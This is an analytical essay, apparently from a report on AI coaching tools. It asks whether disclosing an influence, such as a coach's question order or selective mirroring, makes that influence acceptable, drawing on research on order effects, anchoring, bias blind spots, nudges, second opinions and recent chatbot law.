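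Someone's first answer can strongly affect their second. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave versions of the trolley problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. In one version, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by flipping a switch that sends it towards one other person. In another, he saves them by pushing a hiker into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Flipping the switch averaged 3.2 when they judged it first, and 4.2 when they judged it right after the push or a similar case with a trapdoor. When the switch came first, 24% gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 45% when the push came first.

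Some of this may be reasonable. A person who has just condemned pushing the hiker may notice that flipping the switch also kills someone, and want to treat like cases alike. Mira might likewise decline a second time because she has learned something about herself, or because she has already said no once, and she couldn't easily tell which reason it was.

The second conversation still gives Mira some evidence. Suppose all 60 people who declined tried the other order, and the only ones who changed their answer were half of the 20 whose conclusions depended on the order. Fifty people would then have declined twice, ten of them with order-dependent conclusions. If Mira were one of the fifty, the chance that her conclusion depended on the order would be one in five, down from one in three. These figures are made up, and she can't know how many people really stick to a first answer.

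### Philosophers do no better

Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose philosophers because they seemed most likely to resist the effect of order. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the main principle at stake in it, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment. The researchers also told half of all participants to reflect, consider arguments on both sides, and think about how they would respond to other versions or wordings of the case. These participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and took about twice as long as the rest.

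The order affected philosophers about as much as other academics, and people who reflected about as much as people who didn't. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even small differences between these groups. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. The gap was smaller among the other philosophers, 42% against 52%, but with only 99 specialists, the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say the results surprised them and that they are still inclined to think enough expertise would protect people from the effect.

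Nobody told the participants that order would affect their answers, so this was not a test of disclosure, but another part of the experiment comes closer to one. Participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, with the outcomes described either as people saved or as people dying. When the description was about deaths, 79% of philosophers took the risky option, compared with 32% when it was about lives saved. Most of the philosophers (62%) said they knew about framing effects like this one, and 13% claimed expertise, but the effect was no smaller among them.

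The experiment replicated the main finding of the same researchers' 2012 study, but not a second one. In 2012, the order of the cases also changed whether philosophers accepted the general principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. When the switch case came first, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% when it came second. In the later experiment the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no detectable difference. So order seems to affect verdicts on particular cases more reliably than the principles people hold. That is modestly reassuring about Mira's general values, but not about her judgment of the job offer, which is a particular case.

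### Warnings about a number

Wilson and colleagues tested what happens when people know the direction of a bias but not its size. They studied anchoring, in which a number someone has just considered pulls a later estimate towards it. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter, lists price estimates, legal judgements and negotiations among the many settings where psychologists have found it.

In the experiment, 408 students at the University of Virginia estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. Most of them first copied down an identification number of about 1,930, supposedly chosen at random, and said whether the number of physicians was higher or lower. Seven groups read a warning that a number in one's head can influence later answers, and a request to avoid this. The warnings differed in their timing and in what they said about the direction of the effect.

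| What students had seen before giving the estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No number | 219 |
| The number, but no warning yet | 745 |
| A false warning that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |
| A true warning that large numbers raise estimates | 487 |
| A true warning that mentioned the identification number | 539 |
| The same warning, given after they had copied the number | 501 |

The 745 comes from students who gave an estimate, read a warning and then had a chance to revise it. They lowered their estimates, but not by enough. Every group that had seen the number, with or without a warning, gave significantly higher estimates than the group that had not.

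Wilson and colleagues call the warnings unsuccessful. The warnings didn't remove the effect, but they may have reduced it by nearly half. Students who had read a true warning averaged about 290 above the group that saw no number, compared with about 530 above it for students who had not yet read one. The comparison is rough, because each group had only about 45 people and their guesses varied enormously. The researchers' main test found no reliable difference between any of the groups that saw the number. But students did adjust in the direction the warning gave, since those who had read the false warning gave higher estimates than those who had read a true one, though they had to guess how much to adjust.

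The students also doubted that they needed to adjust their estimates, because the warnings had convinced them that anchoring affects people in general but not that it was affecting them. On a nine-point scale where 5 meant that the number had no effect, they rated its effect on themselves at 5.23 and on other people at 5.53. Those who said it had no effect on them still gave an average estimate of 365, well above 219.

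Wanting to be accurate didn't remove the influence either. In a smaller experiment with 58 students, the researchers offered a dinner for two as the prize for the best answer, and the number influenced people just as much. Students competing on that question thought they were less affected than others, but as a group they were not.

Knowledge did help in another of the experiments, where students who already knew roughly how many countries belonged to the United Nations ignored an irrelevant number. Similarly, a user who is already sure she wants to move may be hard for any coach to influence, but she also has less reason to consult one.

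### Feeling objective

Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues (2014), in *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies*, found that people who recognize a method as biased often don't trust their conclusions any less. Mira could therefore agree that starting with losses was slanted and still trust her conclusion just as much. Pacific Standard's *What, Me Biased?* describes two of their three experiments, in which 74 Princeton students and then 85 adults online rated the artistic merit of 80 paintings from one to nine. Half of the participants had to press a button that showed an artist's name before they rated each painting. Some of the names were famous, and the researchers had taken the others from a phone book.

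People who saw the names rated the paintings with famous names higher, while people who saw no names rated the two sets alike. Those who saw the names admitted that this way of judging invited bias, yet the students among them considered their ratings as objective as the other group considered theirs. The online participants were also warned that famous names could raise their ratings regardless of quality. After using the method, they thought they had been more objective than they had predicted.

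A participant could believe without contradiction that the method was biased and that she had resisted it. Some participants may have been right. But the group's ratings had shifted, so many were wrong, and the participants had no way to tell which ones.

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Nautilus' *Why You’re Biased About Being Biased* gives the usual explanation, which is that people check for bias by examining their own thoughts, and those thoughts seem rational to them. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) found that people rated themselves as less susceptible to biases than others by one standard deviation (d = −1.00, 95% interval −1.33 to −0.67). The catalogue records the outcome as mixed because people also rated themselves as having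 fewer ordinary shortcomings, which the original study had not found. General self-flattery may therefore explain part of the gap, though the gap was larger for biases. The replication tested the blind spot in general and did not repeat the experiments with paintings.

Mira's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the notice worked. She might sincerely say that she read about the order, took it into account and reached a fair decision, just as the students sincerely said that the number hadn't affected them.

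### Reasons that outlast their source

People can also keep believing something after they accept that their original grounds for it were worthless. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, the unfamiliar task of telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told each student that she had done well or badly, then explained thoroughly that they had chosen her result at random beforehand. Students told they had done well still thought themselves better at the task than those told they had done badly. In the second experiment, other students who watched and heard both the task and the explanation also kept their first impressions.

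One explanation is that the students had found reasons for their results. A student who hears that she is good at spotting real notes may think that she has always been sensitive to other people's moods. The debriefing discredits the score but not her belief about her sensitivity, which might even be true. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested this more directly. They gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, and asked some of them to write an explanation of the link. Even after people learned that the cases were invented, their beliefs about risk-taking still reflected what they had read. The results suggested that this was partly because they had formed an explanation.

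A reflection tool depends on people forming their own reasons. When Mira's coach asks what she would lose, it makes no claim and leaves the answer to her. Psychologists call it self-persuasion when people change their minds by producing the arguments themselves. If her employer emailed her to say that her friends would miss her, she could dismiss it as what an employer would say. But if she tells the coach that her friends keep her steady, she can't attribute the remark to someone else's motives. The remark is also true, and learning that the coach always starts with losses doesn't make it false. She can check each of her reasons and find nothing to take back, but that check leaves out any gains she never thought of.

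*Sources of Mental Contamination* (2000) proposes a related reason people miss such influences. To detect a bias, they have to trace a thought to its source, which is harder when that source resembles the source of the judgement they are trying to make. Mira's remarks about her friends and her decision about the job both come from her, so the remarks don't stand out as something to correct for. This may also be why warnings had so little effect on the people using autocomplete, who were writing their own essays.

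Cognitive dissonance theory, the most famous account of self-persuasion, has had trouble with replication. It holds that people who freely say something they don't believe feel uncomfortable and change their belief to match. In a well-known experiment from the 1950s, people paid one dollar to tell someone that a dull task was fun later said they had enjoyed it more than people paid twenty, supposedly because the smaller sum gave them less of an excuse. Vaidis et al. (2024) repeated a later version of this research in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, some of whom wrote essays in favour of a rise in tuition fees. Students who could choose whether to write the essay changed their attitudes no more than students who had to, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. That counts against the idea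 that a feeling of free choice drives the change. Sleegers et al. (2024) add in *When Replication Fails* that they tested a single method and didn't set out to disprove the theory.

However, students in both groups ended up favouring the rise more than students who had written about something neutral. So putting a case into words seems to have persuaded people somewhat, whether or not they chose to. For a coach, this is the most important part of the research, because its users spend most of their time putting things into words. It also suggests that a designer couldn't prevent self-persuasion just by letting Mira skip questions.

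### When knowing does help

Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* quotes Wilson and Brekke's own survey of the research, which found that making people aware of an influence sometimes removed it, sometimes led them to adjust too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing. We would expect such mixed results if people know they should adjust but have to guess by how much.

Research on priming has found overcorrection. Recently using a word such as "kind" makes people judge a stranger as kinder, but when Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) reminded people of the earlier task just before they judged someone, those people adjusted so far that their impressions moved the other way. Mira could overcorrect too. Suppose again that 40 people would decline after either opening. If the notice made ten of them distrust their reluctance and take the job, their conclusions would depend on the notice.

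A fuller explanation can work better than a bare correction. Ross and colleagues told students that their scores were false, and also gave some of them "process debriefing", a discussion of how first impressions outlast the evidence for them. This generally removed the students' mistaken views of themselves. A coach could similarly tell Mira that starting with losses will have led her to think of more reasons to stay, and that those reasons will still seem convincing once she knows this. But the students could rely on the fact that their scores were no evidence of their ability, whereas Mira's reasons are relevant to her decision, so she would still have to decide how much to discount them.

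Timing may matter as well. *Non-Conscious Influences on Consumer Choice* (Fitzsimons et al., 2002) describes research by Menon and Raghubir on people who judge things by how easily examples come to mind. People relied on this ease less if they learned beforehand that it was a poor guide, but it still affected their judgements if they learned this only after experiencing it. That favours telling Mira about the order before the first question. But the timing of the warnings about anchoring made no detectable difference.

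The most useful exception is an exercise called considering the opposite. In a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about research with mixed results. Reading such research usually leaves both sides more convinced. This still happened when participants were asked to be as fair as a judge, but not when they were asked at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in 2000 that car experts' valuations depended much less on a suggested price when the experts first had to think of arguments against it.

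This exercise avoids the hardest of Wilson and Brekke's conditions, because a person doesn't need to know how large the bias is. Mira would think about the gains as thoroughly as she had thought about the losses, and then decide again whether to stay. To do this, she needs to know what the opposite is, which is clear if the notice says that the coach starts with losses. It is much less clear what she should consider instead if the coach tends to repeat her remarks about her friends, or to stop as soon as she states a decision.

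## If people are still moved after being told, have they accepted the influence or failed to resist it?

Suppose Mira reads the notice, lists what she would gain by moving and still decides to stay. The order of the questions may still have influenced her, but that wouldn't by itself make the decision any less hers. A man who puts his alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom knows it will get him out of bed. Knowing this doesn't stop it from working, and he wants it to work. Someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion also knows about the influence on her, but one line still looks longer whether she likes it or not. If an experiment recorded only whether an influence survived disclosure, its results wouldn't show whether people wanted the influence, couldn't resist it or didn't care.

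Most of the evidence comes from research on nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that change what people do without removing any options or making them much more expensive. Researchers have mainly studied defaults, the options people get if they do nothing.

### Defaults that survive a warning

The philosopher Luc Bovens (2008) suggested in *The Ethics of Nudge* that nudges "typically work best in the dark". For example, if students learn that a cafeteria has rearranged its food to improve their diet, the arrangement may have less effect on them.

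Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this idea in *Warning* (2015) with an imaginary advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person wants in case she becomes too ill to tell her doctors. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers, about 50 years old on average. They chose an overall goal and then made decisions about five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube. They could ask for each treatment, decline it for the sake of comfort, or leave the decision to someone else.

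Each person received a form on which the researchers had already ticked an answer to every question. The researchers chose at random whether those answers favoured comfort or a longer life. Some people learned about this before they began and others after they finished, and both groups learned that other participants had the opposite answers ticked. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows how often people chose comfort for the five treatments.

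| When people answered | First form favoured comfort | First form favoured longer life | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |
| Second form, told before the first | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues say the warning may have weakened the defaults' effect but didn't eliminate it. The ticks even influenced answers on the second form, which had no ticks.

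The choices in that experiment were hypothetical, but Bruns (2019), in *Environmental Policy*, describes an experiment with real money, first published in 2018. Each of 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg received €10 and could give some of it to a fund that buys and cancels permits to emit carbon. One group typed an amount into an empty box. The others saw a button for giving €8 and another marked "Different amount". Some of them also saw a message saying that the preselected amount might influence their decision, that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, or both.

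Students with the empty box gave €1.82 on average, and those with the €8 button and no message gave €2.95. Those who had the button and saw one of the three messages gave averages of €3.04, €2.92 and €2.85. The differences between the four groups with the button were not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the message about influence could still have reduced gifts by as much as 55 cents, about half the effect of the default.

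Only 8% of the students who read that the button might influence them gave the €8 it suggested. Nearly all the rest typed in a different amount, yet 74% of the group gave something, compared with 52% of those who had only the empty box. So people can turn down a suggestion, make an active choice and still be influenced by the suggestion. Mira's list of gains is also an active step, but it doesn't prove that the coach had no effect on her.

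Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 on a scale much like Cohen's d (95% interval 0.01 to 0.23). That advantage is doubtful, because it disappeared in the studies that included a group with no nudge, and two corrections for unpublished results reduced it to about zero, although a third raised it to 0.40. Some of the disclosures also asked participants to help the researchers, which may have increased compliance. The pooled results give no sign that disclosure generally weakens nudges, but about 88% of them concern defaults, and only two studies took place outside a laboratory or a website.

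### Transparent and effective, or transparent and still not chosen?

Defenders of nudging find these results encouraging. If nudges worked only on people who didn't know about them, a government would have to choose between being honest and being effective. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that it can be both, which "could help ease concerns that behavioral interventions are manipulative". In this view, disclosure gives people a fair chance to object, so a government respects them even if they go along with the nudge, much as a doctor respects a patient who hears a recommendation and takes it.

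That comparison doesn't fit the advance directives well, because nobody was recommending anything. The participants knew that other people had received forms with the opposite answers ticked. Loewenstein and colleagues think the effect would have been stronger if the ticks had expressed expert advice, and they may be right. But someone who follows an expert's advice has a reason to, and these participants had no comparable reason to follow ticks the researchers had assigned at random. Those with no strong preference may have been content with either answer.

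Critics can say that telling people about a nudge doesn't mean they choose to be influenced by it. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer analyses the worry that nudging undermines a person's ability to reason well. If people still reason in the same slanted way after reading a notice, that worry remains.

The best support for the critics comes from Steffel, Williams and Pogacar's *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016). In several of its seven experiments, people imagined renting a flat and chose among 14 upgrades. The rent either included all the upgrades, which people could remove, or included none, and people could add them. The disclosure said which way the format tended to push people and that the landlord had chosen it. When Steffel and colleagues pooled four of the experiments, defaults had about as large an effect with disclosure (d = 1.29) as without it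 (d = 1.16).

One experiment also varied the landlord's motive. He told each of 817 people that he wanted them to choose energy-saving upgrades, either to help the environment or to get a tax break. When he wanted the tax break, people thought his conduct was less ethical, were less keen to deal with him again and chose about one fewer upgrade. But the difference between the two formats was not detectably smaller. If people had been following the default because they approved of it, we would expect it to influence them less when they thought less of the landlord.

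Something similar happened with luxury upgrades, which mainly benefited the landlord. Disclosure reduced the average number of upgrades people chose from 6.1 to 4.9, whether or not the rent had included them. People resisted what the landlord wanted, but this didn't undo the effect of the format. If Mira's notice worked like this, it would make people more willing to move regardless of which question came first, but the order would matter as much as before.

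Defenders could reply that these people didn't disapprove very strongly. Even with the tax break, they rated the landlord's conduct at 4.4 out of 7 on average, slightly on the ethical side of the midpoint. The published results also don't separate the people who thought him unethical from the rest, so we can't tell whether the default influenced them as much as it influenced everyone else.

### Stating a preference first

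Steffel and colleagues then tested whether people could resist the default with some help. Everyone read the disclosure, and some people also wrote down why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item before choosing. People who only read the disclosure kept 8.5 upgrades when the rent included them and added 4.1 when it didn't. Those who also wrote down reasons kept 7.7 and added 5.3, so their gap was 2.4 upgrades instead of about 4.4.

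The exercise didn't make people choose more or fewer upgrades overall. It also didn't seem to work just by slowing them down, because making people wait at least a minute had no such effect in a follow-up study. If the default's influence had reflected what people wanted, an even-handed exercise should not have removed nearly half of it. The part it removed looks more like failed resistance, or like a preference people hadn't formed until someone asked. The rest could still be either acceptance or failed resistance.

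In another experiment, half the participants wrote down their reasons before choosing and the other half afterwards. Among those who wrote afterwards, the reasons favoured the standard versions if those had been the default, but were almost evenly balanced if the upgraded versions had been. The default made less difference to the reasons of those who wrote first, although the difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Asking people to explain themselves is therefore a risky way to check for acceptance. If Mira's coach asked her at the end why she was staying, she would have good reasons to give, but the order of the questions could have influenced which ones came to mind.

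### Did the people who were told actually know?

Both sides assume that people who continued to follow a nudge knew about it. The psychologist Patrik Michaelsen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in *Default Nudges* (2023) that the evidence had falsified Bovens's suggestion about defaults. Michaelsen was more cautious in *Transparency and nudging* (2024). In several studies, about half of the participants or fewer could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. In two others, pointing out a preselected option raised the share of people who noticed it from about a third to almost 60%.

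If many people never took in the disclosure, their unchanged behaviour doesn't show that they accepted the influence or that they tried to resist it. Michaelsen mentions signs that people who understand a disclosure behave much like everyone else, but few studies have tested this.

He also notes that participants had little to lose. Many gave away small sums they had only just received, or did a little extra work for researchers who would decide whether to pay them. Steffel and colleagues offered people free hot chocolate, with or without whipped cream by default. Even with a sign explaining the default, 90% took the cream when it was the default and 2% when it wasn't. Most were probably happy either way, and nobody would say they had lost control of their lives. Mira is deciding where to live, so she is less likely to be indifferent.

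### Could Mira detect each use?

Bovens distinguishes between announcing that one uses a kind of technique and making each use of it detectable. A government that says it sometimes uses defaults has done only the first. He thinks a nudge is permissible only if a watchful person could in principle detect the individual case, so that "everyone can unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so". Meeting this condition doesn't require a label on every form. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, a House of Lords committee took a similar view in 2011, preferring direct disclosure but accepting nudges that a perceptive person could spot.

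The ticked boxes pass this test easily because anyone can see them. Mira can also see that her coach asked about losses first, but she couldn't tell from the conversation that it does so with everyone or that the order matters. The notice supplies both facts. Selective mirroring is harder for her to detect. If the coach repeats four of her remarks about her friends and none about her work, she could discover this by counting them in a transcript, but only if she keeps one and thinks to check it. A general statement that the coach chooses what to repeat would disclose the technique without showing her any particular use of it.

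Passing Bovens's test would mean that Mira could find out what the coach was doing, but she might still be unable to resist it, or might approve of it. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. It also seems possible for a nudge to be transparent but hard to resist. Zaire recognised the advertisements for baby products and still began to doubt her decision not to have children.

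### Four tests

Knowing that an influence survived disclosure isn't enough to tell whether someone has accepted it. The table gives four tests, with the results for Mira that would suggest acceptance and those that would suggest a failure to resist.

| Test | Suggests acceptance | Suggests failed resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Did she want the influence before she met it? | She wanted a coach that would make her take her losses seriously | She didn't want the order to affect her, and it affects people who say this as much as anyone |
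| Does her decision match commitments she recorded beforehand? | She had written that she wouldn't leave her friends for more money | She had written that she would take any good offer that got her out of her present job |
| Does it last? | A week later, without the coach, she still wants to stay | A week later she wants the new job again |
| Does she reverse it when that is easy? | She has a week to change her answer with one click, and keeps it | She changes it |

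The first test works for groups. A designer could describe the order to people before they use the coach, ask whether they want it to affect their answer, and then choose each person's order at random. As a made-up example, suppose that among the people who say no, 60% decline the job after starting with losses and 40% after starting with gains. The order would then be influencing people who had said beforehand that they didn't want it to. If both figures were 50%, while the order still made a difference among those who said yes, acceptance would be the better explanation. Even so, the test would show only how the order affects people who answered as Mira did, not whether it affected her.

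People's answers would depend heavily on how the question was worded. Almost anyone would say no to "Do you want to be biased?", but some people would say yes to a coach that makes sure they don't overlook what they would lose. People might also accept the order without accepting its effect. For example, Mira may think losses are a sensible place to start and still object to a 20-point difference in what people decide.

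In Bruns's study, the students answered questions about how strongly they react against pressure in general. Those who resented pressure most showed no detectable difference from the others in how they responded to the message about influence. This slightly favours failed resistance, since they were the most likely to want to resist. But disliking pressure isn't the same as objecting to this default, and the students answered these questions only after making their gifts.

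The second test needs a standard that the influence hasn't affected. In the advance directives, people's overall goal comes close, because the ticks had no detectable effect on it. More than 75% of people in every group chose comfort. Among those whose first form favoured a longer life and who learned about this afterwards, 80% gave comfort as their goal on the second form, yet the group as a whole asked for life-prolonging treatment in 37% of its decisions about particular treatments. Even if the other 20% had asked for every treatment, they would account for only 20 of those 37 points, so at least 17% of the group's decisions must have been requests for treatment by people whose stated goal was comfort.

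Some of those people may have had good reasons, such as wanting dialysis but not a ventilator. They also gave their goal on the same form rather than beforehand. Still, the example shows how two uses of the same technique could get different results on the test, since ticks for comfort moved most people's decisions towards their stated goal and ticks for a longer life moved them away from it.

Mira's record would have to be specific enough to conflict with one of the answers. If she had written that she values both friendship and her career, either answer would match. Even a clear mismatch wouldn't prove that the coach had overpowered her, because she may have learned something. For example, she might have written that she would take any good offer, then realised while talking that she mainly wanted to get away from one colleague who is about to retire.

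The third test assumes that the order works by affecting what comes to mind. If it does, its influence should weaken as other considerations come up during the week, as the drift towards personal concerns did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. A designer could ask both groups again before anyone has to answer the employer. If the 60 and 40 had become 52 and 48, most of the effect would have been temporary, and someone who acted on the first evening might have made a decision she would soon have reversed. If the gap were still 20 points, people might have accepted the influence, or they might have told their friends their first answer and not wanted to change it.

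The fourth test is more informative when people reverse their decisions. If Mira learns about the order and immediately changes her answer, she evidently hadn't accepted its influence, though she could be overcorrecting. If she keeps her answer, she may approve of the influence, or she may be tired of the question. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, most shoppers who had kept a book still kept it after learning that it was sponsored, which is equally hard to interpret.

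The second advance directive made changing an answer as easy as it could be, since people had to answer every question again anyway. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest three possible reasons the first form still influenced them. It may have led people to think about the choice in a way that made the ticked answer seem reasonable, they may not have bothered to reconsider, or they may have wanted to be consistent. Only the first is much like acceptance, and even then the ticks would have shaped the thinking that led people to accept the answers. A firm that counted every unused "change my answer" button as approval would be counting people influenced in any of these three ways.

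### Why reflection is a harder case than a default

When a tenant learns that her landlord has included storm windows by default, she can ask whether they are worth the extra rent. The default may affect which reasons she thinks of, as Steffel and colleagues found, but it hasn't changed how much she dislikes draughts or how much money she has. She can judge the default by these once someone gets her to consider both options. The people filling in advance directives could likewise have compared each treatment with a goal that the ticks hadn't changed.

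Mira's coach is supposed to help her find out what she values. If it influences her answer, it may also change the standard she would use to judge that influence. This is the regress of endorsement again. Suppose she arrives thinking of herself as adventurous and leaves thinking that loyalty to her friends matters more. Knowing more about the order won't settle which set of values she should judge it by.

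A change in values also makes the tests easier to pass. If Mira's values have changed, her decision will probably last, and she won't want to reverse it. If a designer waits until after the session to ask whether she wanted the influence, she may sincerely say yes. A coach that only brought her friends to mind for an evening would be more likely to fail these tests than one that permanently changed what she cares about. Carlsmith's novel that turns its readers into egoists would pass easily, because the readers stay egoists, don't want to change back, and are glad they read it.

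What Mira recorded before the session is harder for the coach to affect, so it is the best evidence of the four that she accepted the influence on her own terms. But people use reflection tools partly to revise such commitments. A coach that could never lead people to conclusions that conflicted with what they wrote the week before could hardly help those who had misunderstood themselves. If Mira's conclusion conflicts with what she recorded, the coach could have helped her correct a misunderstanding of herself, or it could have replaced her judgement with its own slant.

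She could reduce the ambiguity by also writing down beforehand which reasons would justify changing her mind. Suppose she writes that she would stay if she realised she was only running away from a colleague, but not merely because moving felt frightening. If the conversation then brings up the colleague, she has changed her mind for a reason she had already agreed to accept. If it has mainly made the move feel frightening, she has grounds to doubt her decision, even if fear now seems like a good reason. Her list wouldn't cover reasons she had never thought of, and these may be the most valuable thing a coach can offer.

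The problem is more serious if such tools change people deeply. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured soon faded, so a single short conversation may do little more than a default does, briefly changing what a person has in mind but not her values. But a coach that Mira used every week for a year, and that remembered what she said, would have many more chances to influence her values, and she would have fewer notes from before she started using it.

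## What would have to accompany or replace disclosure?

Of the five statements Mira's coach could make, existing law mostly requires only one, that she is talking to an AI.

### What the rules ask for in late 2026

California's SB 243, published as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It is in force, according to the National Law Review. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it isn't one. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours, and must publish how they handle talk of suicide. They don't have to explain how a conversation works, who pays for it or which views it steers users toward. A product called "AI coach" might not need the notice, because people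 can already tell from its name that it is an AI.

Pluribus News reports that New York's first law on companion chatbots requires recurring reminders of the same kind. The law was in effect by November 2025, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

A second New York law goes much further. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bans twelve features in chatbots that talk with people under 18, including flattery, opinions presented as the chatbot's own, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and any use of personal matters the user mentioned in an earlier session. Under this law, Forethought's coach could not keep its psychological map of a 17-year-old. The version first introduced in the Senate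 listed "coach or counselor" among the roles a chatbot must not claim, and the final text covers any implied professional relationship.

In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), policy analyst Justine Gluck says that states are moving beyond basic disclosures to regulating design. She also warns that several of the bans are vague, so companies may not know where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The law does not protect Mira, who is an adult. It also exempts systems that a business uses for "internal purposes or employee productivity", which might cover a coach her employer provides.

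The European Union's AI Act protects adults. It requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and this rule was due to apply from August 2026. Since February 2025 it has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The designer's totals would help a regulator show that the order of the questions changes decisions. It would be much harder to show that asking about losses first is a manipulative technique, or that staying in a job is a significant harm.

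### Being willing to disclose

AI developers also publish their own rules. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, contains a test for manipulation: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

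The main advantage of the willingness test is that it doesn't require Claude to disclose anything. Mira would have to read a notice, understand it and somehow allow for what it says, whereas the test requires whoever chooses the influence to consider whether they would be willing to disclose it. Suppose the coach's designer is thinking of ending each conversation as soon as the user says she will stay. If the designer would be ashamed to tell Mira about this rule, they should drop it, which benefits her even if she never reads a notice.

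But the test catches only influences that the designer knows about and would rather hide. A designer who sincerely thinks that people overlook their losses would gladly tell Mira about the order. A model applying the test during a conversation has even less information, because one conversation doesn't show how the model's habits affect thousands of people. There is no sign, for example, that anyone was hiding the drift towards personal concerns that Rahman and colleagues found.

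Designers can also easily feel comfortable about a disclosure that will never happen. The advisers who could decline a conflict of interest mostly did so when someone would see their choice. Asking designers whether they would be willing to disclose a design is therefore more likely to restrain them if they expect to explain it to someone competent to judge it.

### Writing down a view first

If Mira wrote down her view before opening the coach, she could compare her later conclusion with one the coach had not influenced. Thinking for herself first might also make her harder to sway.

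In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested something close to the second idea. In their third experiment, 197 people looked at images of tissue and decided whether each showed an invented disease by judging whether it had more dark or light cells. For half of the task, they also saw advice from a simulated AI, which was usually right but always wrong about one kind of image. People who started without the AI misjudged 7% of these images. When the AI's advice appeared, their errors rose to 37%, the same rate as among people who had used it from the start. After the advice stopped, the people who had started with it still made the AI's mistake in 33% of cases. Yet about 81% of all participants had noticed that the AI made errors.

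So practice did not protect people. But they had practised on similar images, not the same ones, and had no earlier answer of their own to compare with the AI's. Mira, by contrast, would write down her view on the same question the coach was about to discuss. In the experiment by Rahman, Cowan and Desai, people ranked the shares themselves before the AI recommended a ranking, and many still changed their answer.

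The note would be more useful to Mira as evidence. If she wrote "leaning towards going" and then declined, she would know that something had changed her mind, and could ask what it was. Without the note, she might remember leaning towards staying all along.

Writing down a conclusion could also make her stick to it just to be consistent. It would be safer to ask her which way she leans, how sure she is, and what reasons she sees for each option. A default had less effect on tenants who wrote down reasons for both versions of each upgrade, but it still had some.

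### A second opinion

A second adviser with nothing to gain is one of the best-supported additions to disclosure. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the coin-jar experiment online with 743 people, using photographs of the jars. He used the average advice from the original experiment instead of recruiting advisers, which let him vary what each person saw. He measured error as the distance from unbiased advisers' private estimates.

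| Advice people received | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | $9.76 |
| One biased adviser, with disclosure | $6.49 |
| One biased adviser, without disclosure | $4.85 |
| One unbiased adviser, described as paid for accuracy | $3.56 |
| One biased and one unbiased adviser, without disclosure | $3.97 |
| One biased and one unbiased adviser, with disclosure | $2.75 |

When a biased adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, adding an unbiased adviser cut people's average error by 58%. (The 53% given in the article doesn't match its averages.) Disclosure was associated with larger errors when people had only the biased adviser, whose advice was also worse in that case. It was associated with smaller errors when they had both advisers, apparently because they then knew which one to believe.

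Robertson's simulated advisers couldn't react to having a rival, but Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, found that real advisers do. They used the grid of dots from their earlier work. The first adviser knew the right number and earned more if the person being advised guessed too high. The second adviser could study the grid but didn't know the number, and was paid for accuracy. Of the first advisers who knew about the second, 78.7% exaggerated by at least ten dots, compared with 50.5% of those who didn't know or had no rival. Those who knew also admitted to caring more about their own pay. People with two advisers still did better, with 48.0% guessing within ten dots of the right number, compared with 29.2% of people with one.

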